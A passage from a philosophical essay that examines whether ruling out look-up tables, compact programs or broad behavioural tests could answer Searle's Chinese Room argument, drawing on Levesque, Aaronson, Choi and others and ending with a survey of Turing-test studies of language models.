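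Ruling out a look-up table helps the systems reply somewhat. It is hard to believe that a man and an enormous list together understand Chinese, and somewhat easier to believe that a man and a program do if the program keeps track of a conversation and draws inferences. But ruling out the list only makes the systems reply easier to accept, and does not show that it is correct.

### Simulating a brain neuron by neuron

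The brain simulator reply replaces the room's program with one that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she understands what someone says to her. The program's answers match hers because its internal organisation matches her brain's. The reply therefore assumes at least as much about the program as any question-and-answer test could show.

Searle was still not persuaded. He imagined a man operating water pipes and valves arranged like the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, with a program telling him which valves to open. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. This argument relies on an intuition that plumbing can't understand, like Leibniz's intuition that someone walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill would find only moving parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it no longer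 relies on what the man fails to understand, since he is only helping the plumbing to run.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil objects that the same reasoning would show that brains don't understand, because concentrations of neurotransmitters are meaningless too. Searle can reply that we know from our own case that brains produce understanding, however they do it. That reply is fair, but it means that looking at meaningless parts is a poor way to find out whether the whole understands. Paul and Patricia Churchland make a related point by imagining a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light isn't an electromagnetic wave.

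Another objection involves replacing the brain gradually. Suppose a disease destroys one of Otto's neurons, and surgeons install an artificial one that Searle controls by radio from his room, following a program. The disease spreads until Searle controls replacements for all of Otto's neurons. Otto talks and behaves just as before, so it is hard to say when he would stop understanding, or whether he would notice. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, you would keep talking in a similar case, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". David Chalmers uses such cases to argue that two systems are unlikely to differ in a basic mental property if small steps can turn one into the other.

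McDermott also used small steps when he turned a model of Aunt Bertha into a look-up table, but with each step his compiler did more of her thinking in advance. Otto's artificial neurons do their work during the conversation, just as his old ones did. Otto's case is therefore a better argument against Searle than McDermott's, but it applies only to systems organised like a brain, and showing that a machine isn't a look-up table doesn't show that it is organised that way.

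Searle allowed behaviour to count as evidence of understanding. He said that if a robot with a simulated brain behaved exactly like a human being, it would be reasonable to think that it understood, but only until we learned that it worked by manipulating symbols according to their form. This is a problem for the reply about memorisation, because a tester who proves that a machine is following a formal procedure has found what Searle thinks should make her stop crediting it with understanding.

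Some critics ask why machines should have to meet a higher standard than other people, whose understanding we also judge by their behaviour. Searle answered that the issue is not how he knows about other people's mental states but "what it is that I am attributing to them". Bishop illustrates the difference with a joke. If someone tells it in Chinese, Searle can follow the rules and hand out a suitable response without finding it funny, whereas he gets the joke if someone tells it in English. Searle can tell the difference, but his answers need not show it. Critics add that natural selection couldn't have detected a difference that never shows in behaviour either, so it is puzzling that we evolved more than the right responses.

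### A program that adds

Much simpler programs also show that a general procedure is not enough for understanding. Given enough memory, a short program that adds by carrying can pass an infinite test of addition, and by Choi's definition it knows addition. But few people would say that it understands arithmetic, since it can't explain why carrying works or say how many apples are left when someone has eaten three. The philosopher Fred Dretske was more open than Searle to machines having beliefs, but he agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add. He said that we do the adding and use the machines to do it.

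A defender of the infinite test might answer that the questions were too narrow. The tester could add word problems, ask for reasons and give the machine mistakes to correct. Choi likewise treats explanation as an extension of the domain, in which the system must give correct justifications as well as correct answers.

This is a sensible way to improve the test, but it helps because it makes the test broader, not because it makes it infinite. A machine can easily produce an infinite range of correct answers by repeating a single step. Twenty good questions about why carrying works could reveal more about someone's grasp of arithmetic than a million sums of thirty-digit numbers.

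Choi distinguishes knowing from understanding. His example is a man who can add only single digits, with a carry, but who multiplies numbers of any size by adding repeatedly on a scratchpad. Choi says this man knows multiplication, but leaves open whether he understood anything when he acquired the procedure. He reserves the word "understanding" for the ability to construct and modify procedures, which he leaves to future work. His definition of knowing therefore can't supply the last step of the argument from infinity, which is supposed to establish understanding.

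### Two readings of the same answers

A program could take two strings of strokes and write one after the other, so that the inputs /// and //// give ///////. Someone who reads the strokes as tallies will say that the program has added 3 and 4, while someone who reads them as text will say that it has joined two strings, as a word processor does. Both will find its output correct for every pair of strings, however long.

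A tester can tell Kripke's quus from addition by asking for a sum where the two give different answers. But both readings of the stroke program give the same output for every input, so asking more questions can't help her choose between them.

Electronic circuits provide less artificial examples. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe a device whose output voltage is high if at least one of its two inputs is high. If high voltage stands for "true", the device is an OR gate, whose output is true when at least one input is. If high voltage stands for "false", the same device is an AND gate, whose output is true only when both inputs are.

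| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true OR true = true | false AND false = false |
| high, low | high | true OR false = true | false AND true = false |
| low, high | high | false OR true = true | true AND false = false |
| low, low | low | false OR false = false | true AND true = true |

The ambiguity can also begin before anyone assigns meanings to the voltages. The device has three voltage ranges (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 volts), and the table counts the middle range as high. If we count it as low instead, the output is high only when exactly one input is high, which is a third logical function, "exclusive or".

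Arithmetic allows similar changes. Papayannopoulos and colleagues take an adder and let each number *x* in its inputs and output stand for 2<sup>*x*</sup>. When the adder computes 2 + 3 = 5, we can read this as 4 × 8 = 32. Slide rules use the same relationship. The user adds two lengths by sliding one scale along the other, but she reads off a product because the scales are logarithmic.

Philosophers disagree about what makes one reading of a gate the right one. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, argues that some of the deciding facts must lie outside the gate, because the gate is physically the same whichever way it is read. He thinks these are facts about what its voltages represent. Egan replies, in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, that the outside facts are causal, such as how changes in the voltage reaching a device's sensors affect its behaviour. Chalmers accepts that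 some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming. On either Shagrir's or Egan's view, a tester who knows only the input and output voltages lacks some of the relevant facts.

A whole language is harder to reinterpret than a logic gate, because each new reading of "hamburger" has to fit the readings of "cow", "restaurant" and "burned", and everything the machine says about them. A broad test may leave only one reading that anyone would find natural. The tester could then reasonably adopt it, but Searle asked whether the symbols mean anything to the machine.

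Searle later made the much stronger claim that computation exists only relative to an observer, and that one could interpret the molecules in a wall as running the word processor WordStar. Chalmers, Block and others replied that if the input had been different, a computer would have gone through different states, as its program specifies, but a wall would not. Bishop defends the narrower claim that if we already know the input for some period, we can match the states of a simple counter, or even a rock, one by one to the states a program goes through on that input. He concludes that if running a program were enough for conscious experience, rocks would have it too.

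Unpredictable questions are a good answer to the rock example, because nobody can prepare the matching before the questions arrive. The number of possible sequences grows too fast, just as it does for a look-up table. The test therefore shows that a machine responds to its input in a way that a rock doesn't. But the stroke program, the gate and the adder also respond properly to every input, and each can still be interpreted in more than one way.

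### Choi's answer to the third premise

Choi disputes Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics. He treats syntax as the selection and ordering of components. "The cat sat on the coffee" contains a wrong word, while "The mat sat on the cat" has the right words in the wrong order. Long multiplication also involves selecting the right operations and applying them in the right order. Choi says that if the arrangement of operations gives the correct output for every input, there is nothing more to meaning in that domain.

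He applies this claim only where three conditions hold:

1. Someone can specify the domain well enough to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, whether by its own structure, as in arithmetic, or with the help of an evaluator.
2. There is a principled way to tell when outputs are independent, so that paraphrases don't inflate the count.
3. Correctness doesn't require anything beyond the arrangement of operations, such as phenomenal experience, which is what it feels like to be in a mental state.

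The last condition leaves out much of what Searle had in mind. Loginov and colleagues say that his argument is about "conscious semantic understanding", a conscious grasp of what the symbols mean. Choi can reasonably set this aside in a paper about intelligence, but he can't then use the result to show that the room has this kind of understanding.

Choi argues that the ambiguity disappears once somebody specifies the domain, writing that "The arrangement plus the domain constitutes meaning; neither alone does." The stroke program adds if its domain is arithmetic and joins if its domain is text. But Searle's premise was about syntax *by itself*. If an arrangement needs a domain before it means anything, Choi has accepted the premise as Searle worded it. They disagree about whether what has to be added is a standard of correctness, as Choi thinks, or a mind, as Searle does.

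It also matters that the user specifies the domain. The same program can add numbers for a tester or join text for an editor, depending on what each decides the strokes are. Searle always allowed that symbols in a computer have meaning for the people who use it, so a domain chosen by the user gives him no reason to change his mind.

The surroundings might specify the domain instead. Suppose turnstiles at a museum's two entrances each print a stroke whenever a visitor comes in, and the stroke program combines the two strings. The result plausibly represents the number of visitors even if nobody reads it. Many philosophers think mental states get their content through causal connections like this. Dretske also required the right history, which a machine might acquire by learning. If any of these theories is correct, a machine could have meaningful states without an outside interpreter. But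 a tester couldn't detect this from the answers, because the same program would print the same strokes if it were connected to nothing.

Searle rejected these theories. He imagined adding to the room a ticker tape that prints digits from a video camera, and said that the man would just have more meaningless symbols to process. But he never explained in detail how brains do any better. Pylyshyn complained that Searle treated intentionality as if it were a substance the brain secretes.

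Choi avoids the problem by rejecting the distinction between original and borrowed intentionality, for brains as well as machines. He says intentionality is just the existence of a transition function, the fixed rule that a system applies at each step. But the stroke program applies the same rule whether the strokes stand for numbers or text, so the existence of the rule can't determine which they stand for.

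Choi also argues that meaning must be readable from text alone. Someone who has seen a dog bark and someone who has only read about dogs can both write "the dog barked", and nothing in the sentence shows which of them wrote it. This is true, but it supports Searle at least as much as Choi, because it means we can't use a written answer to find out whether its author has had any contact with dogs.

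Choi calls his account "a competing frame rather than a refutation" of Searle's position on its own terms, but he also says that the third premise fails within the domains he covers. The first, more modest description is the accurate one, because he explains clearly how a machine can do everything a well-defined task requires and then proposes to call this meaning.

### If understanding is a capacity

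Functionalists have a more direct answer to Searle. They define a mental state by its causes, its interactions with other states and the behaviour it leads to. On this view, understanding Chinese means being able to follow what people say in it, draw conclusions, notice mistakes, answer and act accordingly. Once we have explained how a system does all this, there is no further fact about whether it really understands, just as there is no further fact about whether someone can really swim once we have explained how she moves through the water.

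Kurzweil says it is contradictory to claim that a machine speaks Chinese but doesn't understand it. Daniel Dennett thinks Searle confused meaning with consciousness of meaning. Syntax might be enough to give a system's states meaning even if it can't make the system aware of that meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the practical worry that if a machine used language as well as we do in every context and still lacked "real" understanding, then real understanding would be impossible to test for and would add nothing to what we use language to do.

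This challenge is serious because it is hard to say what Searle's additional requirement for understanding contributes. He can point to the difference between hearing a sentence in his own language and hearing one in a language he doesn't know. A functionalist can reply that these experiences also differ in what they enable him to do. The man in the room is an exception only if we ignore the second mind that Cole and others think he might be running.

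But a functionalist doesn't have to credit every machine that passes a test with understanding. The philosopher Georges Rey complains that Searle confuses functionalism with behaviourism. Behaviourism treats the mind as a black box, while functionalists care how a system produces its answers. Rey sketches a modest mind that perceives things, makes inductive and deductive inferences, chooses actions in light of its goals, and translates language into and out of its own internal representations. The adding program does only a very narrow kind of calculation and can't do the rest. A machine could also use general rules to handle the conversations that testers usually try and still lack most of these abilities.

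Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt distinguish two forms of strong AI. One holds that any program that passes the Turing test must understand, and they accept that Searle refuted it. The other holds only that a computer can be programmed to satisfy our ordinary criteria for understanding. They defend this by examining actual programs, and argue that understanding is easier to establish in a machine than in a human being because we can see how the machine works. Their case relies on what they find inside the programs, and would be much weaker if they knew only that the programs weren't look-up tables.

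If functionalism is true, passing the infinite test can be part of the evidence that a system understands. But a tester can't use her results to argue for functionalism, because Searle expects the room to give the same answers and denies that they show understanding.

### The Peircean reply

Loginov and colleagues question whether Searle's room could give those answers. They draw on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of sign. Icons resemble what they stand for, as portraits do. Indices have a real connection to what they stand for, and the paper includes words such as "here" and "now", whose reference depends on the situation. Symbols depend on convention. Loginov and colleagues argue that an unrestricted conversation includes all three, and that the man in the room would either begin to understand some of these signs or fail the test.

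The Chinese characters for one, two and three are icons, because they consist of one, two and three strokes. If a tester writes them in order and asks the man to continue, the man may guess that the next character means four. When he finds the right character in the rule book, he has learned a word of Chinese. Searle could switch to a script without such clues, but a tester can also use diagrams, arrows or poems laid out in the shape of their subject. If Searle bans these too, the conversation is no longer unrestricted.

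To test indices, the tester puts a can of Coca-Cola on the table in front of the man and asks in Chinese what is there. Whoever wrote the rule book couldn't have known what she would bring. She can also ask how long they have been talking, and he has no clock. Conventions cause a similar problem if she asks him to play a game in which he may answer only yes or no. After enough rounds, he may work out which character means yes.

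These examples show that Searle was too quick to assume that a man could run the program for years without learning anything. But what the man learns depends on his own knowledge of counting, games and conversation. A computer running the same program would have no such knowledge of its own, so his guesses don't show that the program produces understanding. Loginov and colleagues respond that Searle's argument relies on the man's confidence that the signs mean nothing to him. That confidence is harder to maintain once he has recognised a few of them. Searle could still say that the man understands those few signs despite the program, and that the rest still mean nothing to him.

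The can and clock examples work better against a table than against a procedure. A rule book that listed an answer for every object and every length of time would have to be enormous, but a procedure could convert digits from a camera and a clock into a reply. In a 2015 interview, Searle said that the man in such a room would still receive only symbols and learn nothing about what caused them. Loginov and colleagues answer that he would gradually notice one group of symbols whenever a red can was in front of the camera. But he sees only the symbols, so he can notice only that some go with others. He needs a clue from somewhere else to connect them with cans. Their best response is that if he has no access to the system's connections with the outside world, part of the system lies beyond him, so his ignorance is weaker evidence about the whole.

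The paper also replaces the rule book with training. A man who knows no Chinese sees long sequences of Chinese text, each with the last item missing, and predicts that item before finding out what it was. After an enormous number of attempts, he can write fluent answers to new questions. This is an idealised version of how developers train large language models, and it is meant to represent the objection that these models are only "stochastic parrots", which combine words by probability. The man has clearly learned something general, yet people who share Searle's intuition will still say that he understands nothing. The paper replies, as before, that training on text alone may not be enough for an unrestricted conversation, and that adding contact with people and things makes it harder to insist that the text means nothing to him.

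Loginov and colleagues argue only that Searle hasn't shown functionalism to be false. They don't claim that it is true, or that good conversation proves understanding or consciousness. This is a more promising way to use a demanding test against Searle than accepting his description of the man and then arguing that the man has a procedure, because it challenges the description itself. It also gives testers a reason to ask about the situation they share with the machine, which sums never involve, however long they are.

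### An answer for each sense of understanding

If understanding means competence, passing a test that rules out a look-up table is good evidence of it, at least for the kinds of questions the tester sampled. This doesn't meet Searle's objection, because he already granted that the man in the room is competent.

If understanding is a matter of internal organisation, ruling out memorisation only partly meets the objection. A machine that could not have stored its answers must reuse some rules, so it has more organisation than a table, but perhaps no more than the rule for carrying in addition. To show that a machine understands a story in Schank's sense, a tester would need to ask how the events are connected and, preferably, examine the machine's internal workings.

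Ruling out memorisation does not establish original intentionality. Searle stipulates that the man in the room follows a general procedure, and the stroke program follows one perfectly although nothing in its answers settles what the strokes are about. If a causal or functionalist theory of meaning is correct, some machines that pass may well have original intentionality, and Searle would be wrong about them. The evidence would have to come from the theory and from facts about how the machine works and what it is connected to. If Searle is right that this kind of understanding also requires consciousness, a tester would need evidence of consciousness too, and the absence of a look-up table provides very little.

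## What a compact program must contain

Some of Searle's critics argue that a giant look-up table is impossible, and that any program small enough to exist would need much of what we expect to find in a mind. They say the Chinese Room story persuades us because we imagine a simple mechanism. They don't claim to prove that anything in the room understands Chinese. To judge their argument, we need to know what a program must contain in order to be small. Addition is the easiest case to check.

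### The Summation Room

Levesque points out that the effect of memorising a rule book depends on the book. He calls a book Type 1 if someone could memorise it and behave correctly without gaining the ability, and Type 2 if memorising it would give them the ability. A Chinese course written in English is Type 2. Its first page could tell the man in the room to translate each message into English, think of a reply and translate the reply into Chinese. This does not help defenders of strong AI, because the course relies on the man already knowing what "dog" means. They need a book for Chinese as a first language. Levesque claims that there are no Type 1 books for Chinese. If so, Searle is wrong to say that he could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese.

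Nobody in 2009 could describe a real book for Chinese, so Levesque replaced Chinese with arithmetic. In his Summation Room, a person who can't add receives twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum.

Book A is a look-up table with ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels, the last of which gives the sum. Levesque agrees with Searle that someone using this book, even from memory, would not be adding, any more than if he phoned a friend for the answer. But the book would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries. Even if the universe had 10<sup>100</sup> atoms, Levesque's generous estimate, each atom would have to hold 10<sup>100</sup> sums. A partial table with 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which Levesque considered the most anyone could build, would contain the answer to a random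 question about once in 10<sup>180</sup> attempts.

Book B is a pamphlet with four procedures, each of which uses the one before:

1. Find the sum of two digits in a ten-by-ten table.
2. Add a digit to a three-digit number, working from the right and carrying.
3. Add twenty digits, one after another, to a starting number.
4. Do this for the rightmost column of the twenty numbers, starting from 000. Write down the last digit of the result, use the other two digits to start the next column, and continue to the left.

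Three digits are always enough for a column, because twenty nines make 180 and the carry is never more than 19.

Two more books fall between these extremes. Book D is like Book B but handles two digits at a time. Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers.

| Book | Stored sums | Method | Is the person adding, according to Levesque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10<sup>200</sup> | Looks up the whole answer | No, but the book can't exist |
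| B | 100 | Works one digit at a time | Yes |
| C | 10<sup>20</sup> | Works ten digits at a time | Yes, in base 10<sup>10</sup> |
| D | 10,000 | Works two digits at a time | Yes, in base 100 |

### Why the person counts as adding

Strictly speaking, the user of Book B knows only how to add twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque says that we extend him a "courtesy" when we say that he can add, because another page or so of instructions would let him handle any list of numbers of any length. Nobody could extend Book A this way. Levesque would not extend the courtesy to someone who used Book C's device only to add two ten-digit numbers, because a single look-up doesn't even suggest how to add a longer list. So the same device can be a mere look-up table in one task and part of an adding procedure in another.

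Levesque argues that once the answers are too numerous to store, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. This is his reply to the objection that some devious Type 1 book might still give the right sums without a giant table. If a method does this without outside help, and works for any list or would do so after trivial changes, he would call it addition, however strange it looked. He compares it to a method published in 1962 that looks nothing like what children learn but is still multiplication. For two numbers of 1,024 digits, that method needs about 59,000 single-digit products, while the school method needs more than a million.

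Levesque doesn't prove that every possible method would work like this, and his answer is partly a decision about how to use the word "add". If any self-contained procedure that reliably produces sums counts as addition, which seems fair, everyone who passes the test without a table is adding. But Levesque set out to show that the behaviour requires "appropriate mental qualities", and it is less clear that following the pamphlet requires any beyond the ability to follow instructions.

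### From addition to Chinese

Some conversations are easier to fake than a sum. Levesque's example is a baseball fan who says nothing but "I love the Yankees!" But the Summation Room only has to produce 12 characters in response to 200, and an unrestricted conversation in Chinese is much harder than that. Levesque thinks it ludicrous to suppose that a trick could produce such a conversation if no trick can produce the sum, and he leaves it to Searle to explain how one could.

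The comparison with addition makes it likely that a real rule book for Chinese would take messages apart and work on the pieces, but it doesn't show that the man who memorised the book would understand Chinese. Someone can add without knowing that the marks stand for numbers, but he can't understand a sentence about a hamburger without knowing that it is about a hamburger. The comparison shows that the man would know how to produce good Chinese replies, which Searle had already granted.

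Levesque argues that people can have an ability without realising it. If Bob speaks French and French is Alice's first language, Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language, but he may not know that he does. This is true, but Bob is missing only a fact about Alice. He understands every French sentence he says, whereas the man in the Chinese Room doesn't know what his own sentences mean.

Large language models now give a better idea of what a real book might look like. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is tiny compared with any table of conversations. Its instructions are mostly to multiply and add. A man working by hand at one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word.

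Even if the man could memorise the parameters and do all the arithmetic, it is hard to see how he would learn which character means "dog". The model may well contain structure that reflects Chinese grammar and facts about dogs, but this structure is spread across billions of numbers, none of which would mean anything to him. A compact book can therefore contain something like knowledge without teaching it to the person who memorises it. This is a problem for Levesque's claim about the man, but not for the claim that the program has a rich internal organisation.

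### Polynomial and exponential growth

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson describes critics who say that Searle encourages us to picture a program that is simplistic inside, like the giant look-up table. They agree that such a table wouldn't understand anything, and they consider it a philosophical fiction. But to explain how a compact program could be so efficient, they say, we would have to suppose that it used abstract concepts, could learn and reason, and had "all sorts of other internal furniture".

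Computer scientists measure efficiency by how the time or memory a task requires grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Polynomial growth, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>, usually remains manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, soon becomes unmanageable. When *n* is 100, *n*<sup>2</sup> is 10,000 and 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. Aaronson likens the difference to that between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He admits exceptions, since a program that took 1.00000001<sup>*n*</sup> steps would be much faster in practice than one that took *n*<sup>10,000</sup>. But he thinks the distinction is more useful than the one between finite and infinite, which puts a pamphlet and Book A in the same category.

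Aaronson also connects efficiency with what we ordinarily call knowledge. If we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, we could be asking whether she has an internal procedure for answering a large, perhaps unlimited, set of questions. He suggests adding that she must be able to answer in a reasonable time. Most people can work out that 43 × 37 is 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, even though the two answers contain the same information.

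Aaronson says that if the critics are right, two programs could behave identically, yet only one would be sentient, because it used polynomial rather than exponential resources. He finds this "extremely interesting" but is reluctant to take a position. His own argument with Penrose was about whether a computer could pass the test at all.

One difficulty is that a rate of growth describes a series of longer and longer tests, whereas a machine in a one-hour test uses a particular amount of time and memory. Aaronson raises a related doubt in a footnote, about whether it makes sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrarily long conversations. If having a mind depends on actual size, the critics need to say where the limit is and why a slightly larger machine would lack a mind. If it depends on growth, whether this machine has a mind seems to depend on how much bigger it would have to be for tests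 that nobody will give it. Choi's intelligence density raises the same question. The critics can avoid it by treating efficiency as evidence of the right internal organisation rather than as what makes a machine sentient.

### Small programs that search

A program can be small without containing anything like concepts. Van Emden and Vellino show this in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* with the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. One way to play it is to look up the best move in a table of about 4 million positions. Another is to use a tiny program that contains the rules of chess and searches through possible moves and replies to the end of the game. That program needs very little memory but an enormous amount of computation, and it doesn't need an idea such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

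Other programs use moderate amounts of both memory and time. One kind recognises features of a position and matches them to a move. Another divides the endgame into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only a few moves ahead. These programs contain something closer to a chess player's ideas. Van Emden and Vellino argue that if memory and processing power both cost money, the cheapest adequate machine would run a program of this intermediate kind.

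The paper also retells a story from Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two chess masters played the side with the queen against a table written by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories. They should have won, but they failed repeatedly. Thompson could not tell them the key ideas behind the table's defence, and they could not get them from the program either. Michie used the term "human window" for programs that a person could both understand and carry out. Thompson's table fails the first condition, because a person could look up its moves without understanding them. The simple search fails the second, because a person could understand it but not finish it.

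The critics therefore need to limit time as well as size. Even then, an efficient program might rely on shortcuts that no human would recognise as ideas. Van Emden and Vellino say that we need things like goals and features of a position, which explain what a machine does, before we can call its activity cognitive. They don't claim that these amount to thought.

Kristina Šekrst and Sandro Skansi put more emphasis on time in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, and they argue that it is. They distinguish computing an answer from solving a problem. A look-up table computes answers almost instantly, but only because somebody already did the work of filling in its entries, so they say it doesn't solve anything. They add that a computer can reuse memory but not time. They say we would be more tempted to attribute a quick reply from thousands of linked computers to an intelligent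 mind than a brilliant reply that one small machine took far longer to work out.

Šekrst and Skansi conclude that efficiency on certain problems seems necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, since an ordinary computer multiplies ten-digit numbers easily without being conscious. But their evidence is mostly about when we would be inclined to call something conscious. A long delay might make us doubt that anyone in the room understood us, and we could be wrong. Judged by speed alone, the look-up table would also do better, so they need the further idea of solving a problem. They describe a real solution as elegant, efficient and self-sufficient, but they don't give a precise test for whether something is a real solution.

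### Adding compression to the Turing test

Dowe and Hajek linked compression with inductive learning, which means finding general patterns in particular cases. For this reason, they required a machine that takes Turing's test to have a compressed representation of its subject. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) consider inductive learning perhaps the most important part of intelligence, and say that we count Newton, Darwin and Einstein as great thinkers mainly because they were so good at it.

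They explain the link with compression using minimum message length, a way of choosing between theories. Suppose we send some data in a two-part message that first states a theory and then gives the data with the theory's help. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest. For example, the data might be a list of the first thousand square numbers with three misprints. If the theory is "these are the squares", the rest of the message only has to correct the misprints. Without a theory, the message must contain the whole list, much as a look-up table does. Extending the theory to explain the misprints would probably lengthen the message more than the corrections do.

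To apply the requirement directly, the tester has to open the machine and measure what is inside, so the combined test is no longer purely behavioural. This helps if we want to exclude look-up tables, but it means we have to accept Block's point that good answers alone don't guarantee intelligence.

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed scoring a program by how small it could make a standard collection of text. Since a program that predicts text well can compress it well, the score would measure some of what the program knows about language. The tester would also have to count the size of the decompression program, because otherwise the builder could store the whole collection in it and shrink the compressed file to almost nothing.

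We also learn little from a program's compactness if the test is narrow. Sanghi and Dowe wrote an IQ-test program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on twelve tests, close to the human average of 100. It could be this short because it only used keywords to recognise a few types of question and then applied ready-made rules. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, people had to rewrite most of the questions for it, and it received the average score for guessing on questions it couldn't read, such as those with pictures. Sanghi and Dowe say that some people might call the program intelligent, but that another possible conclusion is that giving an IQ test requires little intelligence.

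### Performance and reusable organisation

Peter Fagan's *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* uses two separate measures for what a system achieves and how it is organised. Task performance, *W*, is the amount of successful output over some period. Fagan divides it by *I*, the amount of information the system must keep in store to produce that output:

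*κ* = *W* / *I*

Fagan calls *κ* "operational consciousness". If a table stores 10<sup>20</sup> replies of ten symbols each and uses 1,000 of them, its *κ* is 10<sup>4</sup>/10<sup>21</sup>, or 10<sup>−17</sup>. A procedure that gives the same replies and takes up the space of 10,000 symbols has a *κ* of 1. As the maximum question length increases, the table has to grow and its *κ* falls towards zero, while the procedure can stay the same size. Fagan assumes that good replies follow regularities, such as those of grammar and logic. A compact program depends on such regularities.

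This clearly expresses the difference between performance and organisation, but "consciousness" is a misleading name for the ratio. Choi's intelligence density counts the outputs a system could produce, whereas *κ* counts those it has successfully produced. A machine that answers ten times as many questions therefore has ten times the *κ*, even if nothing inside it has changed. With enough use, a printed table of single-digit sums could score higher than a sophisticated program that has just been switched on. The ratio measures how much use a system gets from what it stores, and Fagan gives no independent reason to think this goes along with experience.

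### Searle on size and speed

Since Searle let the man in the room follow any program, he would expect replacing a look-up table with a compact procedure to make no difference to understanding. In 1980 he wrote that no formal principles would ever be enough for understanding, whichever ones a machine used to give the same answers.

Searle also already had an answer to the Summation Room. We may say that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide, just as we say that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle regards both remarks as metaphors that come naturally because our tools serve our purposes. He says the adding machine literally has no understanding, not even partial understanding. In 1990 he added that simulating a mental process is not the same as duplicating it, and that the distinction matters as much for thinking about arithmetic as for feeling angst.

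Searle's "Chinese gym" is a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of part of a neural network. Paul and Patricia Churchland suggested that mental features might emerge from such a system if it were large and complex enough, as they do in the brain. Searle agreed that this was possible but said that it had "nothing to do with computation", because one man could carry out the same computation by doing the steps in turn. Critics can't easily use complexity theory to answer him, because one man doing the work of a thousand needs roughly a thousand times as long, a modest increase compared with the difference between a procedure and a table.

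Churchland and Churchland (1990) report in *Could a Machine Think?* that Searle also insists speed is "strictly irrelevant", since a slow thinker is still a thinker. In their comparison with light, a man waving a magnet in a dark room produces electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is too low by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup> for anyone to see them. Similarly, a room that worked extremely slowly might contain understanding that we would fail to recognise. Searle's principle is awkward for him here, because if speed doesn't affect whether there is understanding, we can't take the room's slowness as a sign that there is none.

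### Weakening an intuition and refuting a premise

The systems reply is easier to accept once we stop picturing the rule book as simple, but the man won't know the Chinese word for "hamburger" however sophisticated the book is.

Churchland and Churchland think Searle's third premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, already takes him "90 percent" of the way to his conclusion. If we accepted the premise only because we pictured an impossible list, we no longer have a reason to accept it, but that isn't a reason to think it false. The Churchlands agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They say the premise may be true, but that Searle isn't entitled to claim he knows it is.

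Searle replied that he had argued little for the premise because he took it to be a logical truth. He said that in the room he could decide that the Chinese symbols stood for chess moves, while someone looking through the window could read them as stock market predictions. He concluded that formal symbols have no meaning of their own. If the premise is a logical truth, the size of a program can't count against it. But the room is then only an illustration, and people who think that the right internal organisation can give symbols meaning will want a separate argument for the premise. To refute it, they would need to explain how organisation does this. A program's compactness can be evidence that its organisation is elaborate, but it can't provide that explanation.

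## Other behavioural tests of understanding

A machine can pass a test of endless sums with one short procedure because the same rule applies to every sum. In other tests, the tester can change the subject, hide the rule or ask the machine to use an idea it has just explained. The table compares these tests by whether the test space is unbounded, whether the items are new to the machine, what a pass rules out, and whether Searle would accept a pass as proof of understanding.

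| Test | Unbounded? | New items? | What a pass excludes | Would Searle accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of any length | Yes | Yes, if the numbers are long and random | A table of sums | No |
| Turing test | Only without a time limit | Yes, if judges write their own questions | A table of conversations, but not every trick | No |
| Total Turing Test | Yes, if it has no end date | Yes | A table, and words with no link to things | Only until he learned that a program ran the robot |
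| Winograd schemas | No | Only until publication | Guessing | No |
| Puzzles of adjustable size | Yes | Only if the starting position varies | A table of small cases | No |
| ARC-AGI | No, but far too large to store | Yes, while the puzzles stay secret | Stored answers and, in the third version, blind search | No |
| Explaining and then applying a concept | No | Partly | A memorised definition | No |
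| Unsolved problems | Yes | Always | A stored answer, even with one item | No |

Searle's answer hardly changes from test to test, because his objection doesn't depend on how hard the test is. The other columns vary more than one might expect. For example, the answers to an unbounded test can be easier to store than the answers to a few hundred secret puzzles.

### Trials of the Turing test

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge chat by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. They ran 1,023 games with students and paid online participants. In some games they told the machine to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that Jones and Bergen later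 repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games, 205 new participants and a newer model.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and expected it to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. They had the model write its own instructions for passing as human instead of giving it a persona they had written. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) tested the older GPT-4-Turbo without a time limit.

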